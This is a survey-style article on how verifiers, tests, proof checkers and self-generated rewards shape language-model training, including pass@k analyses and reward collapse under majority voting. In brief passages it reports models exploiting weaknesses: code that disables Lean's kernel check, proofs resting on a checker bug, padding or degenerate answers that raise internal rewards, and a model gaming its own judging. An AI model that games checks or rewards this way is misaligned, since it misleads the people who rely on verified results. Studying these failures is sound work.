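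Official tests can also reject correct patches. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks that found this problem in at least 59.4% of them. For instance, a test may require a detail of the reference patch that is not in the bug report.

### Tests written by a model

Writing good tests by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have models write them. CodeT, a method from 2022, samples both programs and tests from a model, then selects programs that pass many of the generated tests and behave like many of the other programs. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, point out that the model invents the expected outputs in such methods. If the same model is then trained on the selected programs, the tests are an internal signal, much like a majority vote.

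Rajan lists AceCoder (2025), HardTestGen (2025) and EvolveCoder (2026) among later training pipelines that bring in outside information by checking generated tests against reference solutions. This check can remove tests that reject the reference solution, but it requires a trusted solution to every problem and doesn't show that the remaining tests catch any errors.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure. They had coding agents write tests for 619 software tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had sorted into correct and wrong. The table shows the agent whose tests rejected the most wrong patches and another with more balanced results. The last two columns apply each agent's rates to two hypothetical sets of patches.

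| Author of the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | False-discovery rate if 40% of patches are correct | False-discovery rate if 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | up to 25% | up to 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | up to 34% | up to 87% |

The false-discovery rates are upper limits because Lu and colleagues didn't count inconclusive test runs as rejections. Claude Opus 4.8's tests separate correct from wrong patches better overall, with a Youden's index of at least 0.51, compared with 0.39 for GPT-5.6-sol. But GPT-5.6-sol's stricter tests leave a smaller share of wrong patches in the training set, so they may suit rejection sampling better than GRPO, which also learns from wrongly rejected patches.

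For only 9.2% of tasks did the best agent write tests that detected the original fault, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. However, Lu and colleagues had removed the easiest tasks, and a task with dozens of patches offers many chances for a mistake.

The same set of tests can accept a wrong patch and reject a correct one. In a task about a web server's default network addresses, GPT-5.6-sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so a wrong patch passed. A correct patch failed because GPT-5.6-sol's tests also required an error message when the list of addresses was empty, which neither the bug report nor the official tests require.

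Rajan found many tests that rejected correct code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests intended to block the wrong patches from the SWE-bench audit, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some used a wrong import path or called a function incorrectly. Others asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. Discarding these tests was not enough, because some of the remaining tests passed on both the reference patch and the wrong patch they were meant to block.

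Haeri and Ghelichi traced much of the problem to missing information. They had models write small functions from short descriptions that left out details such as how to handle invalid input. A second model then wrote tests, either from the same description with an instruction to cover unusual cases or from a full list of the rules. Tests based on the description wrongly failed 33% of correct functions, while those based on the rules failed none. On six other tasks with rules from published standards, tests based on the rules caught every faulty function, compared with 32% for tests based on the description. Writing more tests without the rules barely helped.

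### When the program and its tests share a misreading

A model that misreads "50 dollars or more" as "more than 50 dollars" writes the faulty function from the start of this section, and it may also write a test that expects `free_delivery(50)` to be false. That test passes the faulty function and fails a correct one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that this can happen without any pressure to cheat. Having a second agent write the test helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same misreading, for example from reading the program.

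Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing a faulty program affects the tests that language models write for it. They collected faulty programs written by five models, excluding programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. Models then wrote tests either later in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests from a new conversation. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the programs' lines on average, so the difference probably comes from the outputs the tests expected.

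Even without seeing the program, the models missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these misses may come from a shared misreading, and others from cases that the tests never tried. Separating the two would require comparing tests by the program's author with tests by an equally capable but unrelated model, on the same faulty programs. Konstantinou and colleagues' research questions don't include this comparison, and clear measurements of it are hard to find. *Who Verifies the Builder?* treats the need for a different model as an empirical question.

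In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests for programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and itself. Basing the tests on the rules raised the share of correct programs after repair by 38 percentage points in all three cases. If Sonnet were especially likely to miss its own misreadings, the gain might have been larger on its own programs, so the equal gains suggest that it isn't. This evidence is weak, though, because the three models belong to one family and may misread tasks in similar ways.

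Zhang asked whether two frontier models, acting as judges, have particular trouble recognizing their own incorrect programs when those programs passed the tests. The comparison was inconclusive.

### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers avoid the main weakness of tests, because a proof covers every case. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that a proof establishes its statement. A training loop can reward a model for each proof that the kernel accepts.

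Software around the kernel can still let an invalid proof through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that made older versions of Lean report success for proofs the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but Rajan found a similar flaw in a test environment from 2026, where a model's code could switch off the kernel's check.

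The larger problem is translation. Somebody has to turn the original problem into a formal statement, and the kernel can't tell whether the two match. A proof can therefore be valid and still not solve the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several kinds of mismatch:

- **A missing part.** One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The formal version asks only for the inequality.
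- **Contradictory assumptions.** One statement assumed that no smaller number was a period of a sequence, although Lean could trivially prove that one was. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem had a trivial proof.
- **Unexpected arithmetic.** For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change its meaning.

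Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 warnings. This count can't be read as an error rate because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. Only 398 warnings came with a mechanical proof of a defect. Half of these were for one kind of defect in one benchmark, where the files declared statements true without proof, so a model could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

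*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports that human checks found translation errors in 118 of the 371 problems (31.8%) in published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems.

Errors in a formal statement affect a training loop differently depending on whether they make the statement easier or impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with proven defects that made them impossible. Neither model solved any, but after the defects were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. In training, impossible problems waste computing time but don't add wrong solutions. If a statement is too weak, the loop rewards valid proofs of the wrong thing. An AI system called Aristotle solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving a formal version weaker than the one Erdős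 had intended. Nobody had noticed the error until the system found a trivial proof.

Language models can help find translation errors, but not reliably enough to replace human review. On 92 problems chosen for testing, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

Translation also limits the use of proof checkers on ordinary mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision is 84.5%, so about 15.5% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with less than 1% for the programs that match answers against a key.

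## Which problems survive the filter

Even a filter that never makes a mistake biases the training set toward easier problems, because it can keep only correct solutions that the model wrote. Suppose a developer draws eight samples per problem and checks them perfectly. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields 7.2 kept solutions on average, while one that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. All eight attempts at the harder problem fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, in which case the training set contains no solution to it. If half the problems are of each kind, the hard ones supply only about 5% of the training examples.

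More samples make a problem less likely to vanish, but they don't correct the imbalance. With 64 samples, the hard problem vanishes only 4% of the time, yet the easy one still yields 18 times as many solutions. Keeping at most ten solutions per problem, as in ReST-EM, would cut that ratio to about 3. Real checkers add to the bias because the correct solutions they reject are mostly to hard problems. If a checker rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hard problem, as one model judge did on the hardest problems, the hard problem would vanish 81% of the time instead of 66%.

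### Groups in which every sample fails

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if every sample fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues call such a set of samples a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

GRPO favors easy problems less than rejection sampling does, because it ignores groups in which every sample passes and gives rare successes more weight. On the problem with a 90% success rate, every sample passes in 43% of groups. A lone correct solution among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct solution in a group with seven successes gets 0.38. But the weighting has no effect on a problem until at least one sample passes. DAPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, drops groups with identical rewards from the batch, but this doesn't recover the problems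 on which every sample fails.

### How large the skew is

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a popular training set whose makers sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and kept those with the right final answer. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the kept solutions. The makers obtained no correct solution for 51.1% of the problems at that level. The skew toward easier problems was milder for grade-school word problems, most of which are easy enough to yield at least one correct solution.

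The model tends to train least on the same problems round after round. In a ten-round run on science questions in *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the model trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. They also ranked questions by how often the model had trained on them. Averaged over six datasets, 72.4% of the bottom quarter and 91.2% of the top quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

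Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the model in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. They call the gradual loss of solutions to difficult problems "tail narrowing". With eight samples per problem, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved between 53% and 80% of their training problems. The solutions that passed the filter were shorter, more predictable and more often about easy problems than the human-written ones. Accuracy on grade-school problems stopped improving after about three rounds. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the models ended up worse than after training on the human solutions.

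Accuracy improved when Ding and colleagues added a human solution for every problem that the model had failed. They attribute the gain to a better balance between easy and hard problems. But human solutions also contain reasoning that the model might never have produced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better balance from the effect of new information.

The same drift occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. The share of problems that the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight samples rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, the model's accuracy kept improving on the training problems but levelled off on other problems.

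### Does verified training make new problems solvable?

If training mostly repeats what the model can already do, it may never extend the set of problems the model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this happens in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR and measured pass@k for both. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

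The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$ on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In their own training run, Yue and colleagues raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

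Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Across the two problems, its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first success rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't also solve. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical output, though two problems are weak evidence. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the solutions of a much stronger model beat its base model at every $k$.

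Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion but not the measurements. If one of eight samples is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

$$\text{pass@256} = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1.$$

More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can keep concentrating the model's output on a few solutions. On two hard benchmarks, the last 15 of the 20 training passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining and argue that it can hide real gains. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

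Part of that movement must be chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so a fresh set of samples would include correct answers to some "unsolvable" problems even without any training.

A second experiment is harder to explain away. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. GRPO would have produced no update from these groups, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and every sample had the same reward. Chen and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the mean, so the model improved by making failed solutions less probable and other solutions, sometimes including a correct one, more probable.

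Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on what "solvable" means. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 1% raises pass@256 from 23% to 92%, even though the model could already produce the solution. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, and they still call the effect sharpening. The high starting pass@256 supports that interpretation for most of the problems, but the increase doesn't, since learning something new would also raise pass@256.

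Their better evidence comes from the model's internal activity. They planted reasoning mistakes in problems and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from that activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 points in training that they examined, so the model apparently hadn't become better at representing such mistakes.

Losses at high $k$ also vary in size. Cai, Fang and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average across five models, whereas in Chen and colleagues' runs GRPO lowered it from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, because an average can hide them.

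Ordinary RLVR with small groups seems mainly to make existing successes more frequent, and it often loses some rare ones. The experiment with failed groups suggests that much of this loss comes from the choice of updates rather than a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. These experiments cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would behave differently.

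### Lucky answers at high k

Pass@k has a flaw of its own, because it gives full credit for a single right answer however the model reached it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%.$$

Real models guess better than that because they can rule out most of the numbers. A large $k$ can therefore make a base model look more capable than it is when the model produces many different answers with little reasoning.

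In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one sample with both a right answer and sound reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and they spot-checked its judgments by hand. The 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept its lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 samples. The effect was much weaker on two easier benchmarks, and there was no gain on Minerva.

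They also explain how a reward that checks only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for flawed reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of samples with sound reasoning. In a large group, the expected GRPO advantage of a sound solution is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever sound reasoning is more likely to succeed. It is an average, though. A shortcut that reliably produces the right answer to some problem earns as much reward there as a proof does. In their own training run, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the reasoning behind them was still flawed.

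Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six rarely solved problems that they could classify, and the trained model to four of six. On grade-school problems, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. These samples are too small to settle the question for hard competition problems. But the same crossover appears in programming, where guessing is much less likely to pass every test, so lucky answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

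### More samples for hard problems

The most direct remedy is to keep sampling until the hard problems have enough solutions. Tong and colleagues built one training set with 40 correct solutions per problem and another in which the number rose with the problem's failure rate, up to 192. Some problems fell short of these targets even after thousands of attempts. Both sets, and a comparison set made with equal sampling, had about 590,000 examples each.

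Llama3-8B averaged 4.5 points higher across six benchmarks when trained on the difficulty-weighted set than when trained on the comparison set. The gain was only about one point for two stronger models. Tong and colleagues suspect that those models had already learned most of what they could from the problems and would therefore gain more from new problems than from new solutions. Adding a single solution for each missing hard problem made little difference on competition mathematics.

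The approach needed about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, though developers can reuse the resulting data without repeating that work. A separate model wrote all the solutions, so the result shows the value of a balanced training set but doesn't test a complete self-improvement loop.

### Hints and partial solutions

A hint, such as the correct answer in STaR's rationalization step, can replace thousands of failed attempts. Zelikman and colleagues found that with hints, a model learned addition faster and learned several number lengths at once instead of mastering them one at a time. On grade-school math problems, hints barely improved accuracy and supplied solutions to only 1.2% of the training problems.

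Ding and colleagues compared several ways of helping a model with problems on which fewer than half its samples were correct. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B. "Problems solved" is the share of training problems with at least one right answer, and accuracy is the average over three test sets.

| Training data | Samples drawn | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | None | Not applicable | 37.3% |
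| 8 samples per problem | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 128 samples for hard problems | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer as a hint | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Full human solution as a hint | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Feedback from a stronger model | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| First steps of a human solution | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Partial solutions gave the best accuracy here and on two of the other three models, with about a quarter of the samples that brute force needed. The model first tries alone, and after each failure it gets a little more of the human solution, which shortens the search, until it can finish the rest. But this requires a step-by-step human solution for every hard problem, which self-improvement was supposed to make unnecessary. The simpler hint requires only an answer key.

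The table also suggests that the number of problems solved is a poor measure of the training set's quality. Answer hints covered nearly every problem but helped less than partial solutions, which missed almost a tenth of them.

### Curricula

A curriculum changes which problems the model trains on and when. Koh and colleagues' method, AdaSTaR, picks the questions that the model attempted least recently and, among those, the ones it fails most often. While the model is weak, the method also brings easier questions back sooner. AdaSTaR matched or beat ten other methods on six tasks and used 58.6% less compute on average than the most accurate of them.

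Without the easier questions, average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 68.3%, below the standard method's 75.9%. Most of the loss was on a single causal-reasoning task. A model that trains mainly on problems it can't yet solve may gain very little from them.

Chen and colleagues' curriculum for reinforcement learning skips problems that already have a few successes. The trained model matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its ordinary accuracy was somewhat lower than GRPO's, at 75.6% against 77.5% on MATH-500. Stopping training early is another option, and it takes less compute. With a related training method, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

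Cai, Fang and colleagues combined a curriculum with a few solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they drew up to 256 samples per problem, three times over, to find out what the weaker model could solve. The stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and they trained the weaker model on these solutions and then with GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models on average. The method needs only about 60 teacher solutions, but the repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. The gain shows that a few outside solutions can make hard problems learnable, but it doesn't show that rewards alone would have done so.

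### Do hints let in flawed reasoning?

A hint weakens the answer check. On a hard problem without a hint, flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so the filter removes the solution. If the prompt contains the answer, the model can copy it at the end of almost any argument. Suppose 5% of a model's unaided attempts are sound and always reach the right answer, while the flawed ones reach it 2% of the time. Then about 28% of the kept solutions are flawed. If a hint raises the share of sound attempts to 30% but lets every attempt end in the right answer, the filter keeps them all, and 70% of the kept solutions are flawed.

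ReST-EM leaves hints out for this reason. The measurements point the same way, but none is conclusive. Koh and colleagues turned hints off for mathematics because they lowered accuracy. Ding and colleagues found that models given a full solution often skipped steps when they wrote their own. On CommonsenseQA, however, STaR was more accurate with hints, so any harm they did there was smaller than the benefit. A direct count with and without hints on the same problems is hard to find.

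Hard problems may themselves cause some of the harm. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect kept solutions from two versions of the loop, one of which favoured hard questions. That version produced 9% more solutions with flawed reasoning behind a right answer, averaged over four datasets. Right answers with wrong reasoning also became more common when Zelikman and colleagues drew more samples with more randomness instead of using hints, and on addition the model's written working became nonsense.

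Partial solutions may avoid some of this trouble. The model sees the opening steps but not the answer, so it still has to work out the rest, and a solution with a mistake in those remaining steps will usually fail the check. This could be one reason partial solutions improved accuracy more than answer hints did, even though they covered fewer problems.

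## Training experiments that compare ground truth with the model's own agreement

Researchers test what an answer key adds to training by training copies of one model on the same problems. One copy is rewarded for matching the key, and another for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers. Both usually improve at about the same speed at first. On large sets of hard problems, the copy trained on votes later gets worse, sometimes until it gives the same answer to every question.

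### An early match and a late collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each training step, they drew 32 samples for each of 16 problems and used all 32 in both the vote and the update. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each sample's reward with the average of the others, much as GRPO does. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on competition problems outside those sets, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC.

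On 12,000 problems from MATH and on 919 older AIME problems, training with votes worked about as well as training with the answer key. The third set, DAPO (also the name of a training method), has about 17,400 problems and is harder than MATH. On DAPO, accuracy with votes matched accuracy with the answer key at first, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while accuracy with the answer key kept rising slowly. Whichever set the model trained on, its peak accuracy with votes was roughly double that of the original model.

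Because the runs differed in length, the two good results look safer than they are. One pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. Ten passes through the AIME set take only about 570 steps, so that run ended at about the step where the DAPO run peaked. On MATH, accuracy also collapsed when training went beyond two passes, or about 1,500 steps.

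During the collapse on DAPO, the reward from the vote jumped and the model suddenly drifted far from the original model. After 1,200 steps, it answered every question with a string of incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse on DAPO with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different pretraining.

Two other groups observed the same failure while the model could still reason. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. In one response from step 846, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for a wheel's top speed and again answered 0. Rahman and colleagues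 report that the model did this whatever the problem, but they print only these two cases and give no count.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that simplifies a fraction to 109/33, adds 109 and 33 to get 142, and then writes that the sum is 0. In all three examples, only the final answer is wrong, and the vote compares only final answers.

### Five internal rewards

Poorly chosen settings could also cause a collapse, so He and colleagues tuned them thoroughly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five internal rewards, each with its own settings. Majority voting again matched or beat gold rewards early on, and accuracy later fell while the vote's reward kept rising. The five rewards failed in different ways:

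| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass |
| Self-certainty | Concentrated token probabilities | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass |
| Probability of the whole solution | A probable text | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Probable tokens | Repetitive text |
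| Low entropy at each token | Little uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

A solution's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so short solutions have an advantage. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its score by padding a solution with predictable phrases. He et al. used this average for the single-problem runs described earlier, in which only 3 of 25 top answers changed between right and wrong, so those runs are indirect evidence about voting.

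Training on the majority vote collapsed sooner when the vote used more samples. Runs with 32 samples per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer completed the full pass of about 270 steps without collapsing. He and colleagues think a larger vote pushes the model more strongly towards the answer it gives most often.

A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. had expected a longer delay, but the penalty was too weak to restrain the model much. With $\beta = 0.005$, the exact solution lets the odds of the favoured answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

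Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates made training collapse within 20 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to stale rewards, because the later updates in a step use votes from a model that has since changed. But those 20 steps contain 1,280 updates, so the number of updates may explain part of the difference. When they combined all the settings that helped, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

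One internal signal worked better in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. He and colleagues had the model judge its own finished expressions. Its judgments became less accurate around step 200, as it began to exploit its own judging, but their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions kept rising, and the model ended well ahead of one trained on average log-probability. Checking an expression takes only a little arithmetic, so the result may not extend to problems where checking is hard.

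### Slower-moving votes

Shafayat and colleagues removed the feedback between updates and votes by having the original model vote once on every DAPO problem and keeping those labels for the whole run. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar to that from training with the ordinary vote. Fixed labels can be wrong, but they can't all drift towards the same answer. They also can't improve with the model, a drawback Wilson and colleagues found with a frozen voter.

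Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes, and it reached about the same level as training on the full set with ground-truth answers. This held even when they selected easy problems by how strongly the original model's samples agreed, which requires no answer key. The majority-vote reward quickly settled around 0.9, so more agreement could raise it only slightly. Three passes through a third of the problems take only as many steps as one pass through all of them, and the researchers don't rule out a later collapse.

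Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of majority voting with ground-truth rewards. In Co-rewarding-I, the model answers both a question and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. A separate model with 32 billion parameters writes the paraphrases, so this method isn't entirely internal. In Co-rewarding-II, the labels come from a slowly updated copy of the model, whose weights move 1% of the way towards the current model's at each step early in training and 0.01% near the end. Co-rewarding-III combines the two methods.

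The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on either 7,500 MATH problems or about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 72.4% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Gold | 82.6% | 86.6% | 47.0% | 49.4% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 78.6% | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Self-certainty | 80.2% | 82.0% | 43.4% | 42.4% |
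| Co-rewarding-I | 81.2% | 78.4% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Co-rewarding-II | 80.8% | 80.6% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Co-rewarding-III | 81.4% | 81.6% | 51.6% | 48.6% |

With 500 test problems, differences of two or three points could be chance. The clearer pattern is that the answer key helped more on the harder training set. For the Qwen model, its advantage over the majority vote was 2.8 points when training on MATH and 8.0 points when training on DAPO. For the Llama model, the advantage was 0.2 and 6.6 points.

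Paraphrasing alone did not prevent collapse on DAPO, probably because the current model still supplied all the labels. The slow copy stayed stable on both sets and did better than a frozen copy, which reached 78.0% for the Qwen model on DAPO.

Zhang and colleagues highlight a case where Co-rewarding-II beat gold rewards on grade-school problems, 94.0% to 87.2%. The untrained model scored only 27.8% on those problems, far too low to reflect the ability of a model that solves 72% of MATH-500. So much of the gain with either reward probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

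### Small sets of problems

Some of the best results for majority voting come from small sets of problems. In Zuo and colleagues' TTRL method, the model trains on the test problems themselves. Yang, Xia and colleagues (*From the Inside Out*, 2026) repeated this procedure with five models and ran it again with the true answers as labels. They averaged the scores over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Gold | Share of the gold gain achieved with votes |
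|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 38% |

Training with vote rewards improved every model, but the gain as a share of the gain from gold rewards varied widely. Some of the gain from gold rewards is probably memorization, since the model trains on the true answers to the test questions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 7.5% to 62.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with gold rewards, and to 22.1% with vote rewards. In the vote run, its samples soon agreed almost completely, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Qwen3-8B started at 1.5% on AIME 2024, so part of its large gain may again be due to format or length.

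He and colleagues tested whether TTRL can make a model more accurate than its own initial vote. Before training, a vote among 1,024 samples was right on 37.3% of problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. After training, single samples were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. They say the problems came from AIME 2024, but the scores look like AMC scores. The untrained small model scored 28.1% with a vote between two samples, which is no more accurate than a single sample. Yang and colleagues measured 28.1% for the same model on AMC and 7.1% on AIME 2024. Whichever set was used, the trained models clearly exceeded their initial vote, as Zuo and colleagues' model did on MATH-500.

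Small training sets also seem to protect against collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of the DAPO problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32. A run on 40 AMC problems was stable too, and it also improved accuracy on AIME 2024.

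He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, their model had drifted about half as far from the original as it did after training on 512. Shafayat and colleagues, who saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, offer a related explanation. When there are few problems, the model's samples soon agree and the updates stop. In a large set, there are still problems on which the samples disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to raise the reward.

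The most surprising favourable result is from the run mentioned earlier, in which training on 32 problems with wrong majorities still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC. He and colleagues chose problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the original model's votes. One or two votes were right in a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The gain shows that a model can benefit from training on wrong labels, but the votes may not have contained useful information about the problems. Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, so only a run with random rewards on the same 32 problems could show whether the votes contributed to the gain.

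### Differences between models

Most of these experiments use Qwen models, and the results for other models are usually worse. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems each, leaving out problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra pretraining on mathematics, made lasting gains when trained with the majority vote. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

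Self-certainty led to collapse in all of their settings, even though it was among the most stable rewards in He and colleagues' experiments. He and colleagues had tuned it separately, and their comparison covered only a single pass. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on DAPO, training with self-certainty lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.2% to 68.4%. Its stability therefore seems to depend on the model and settings.

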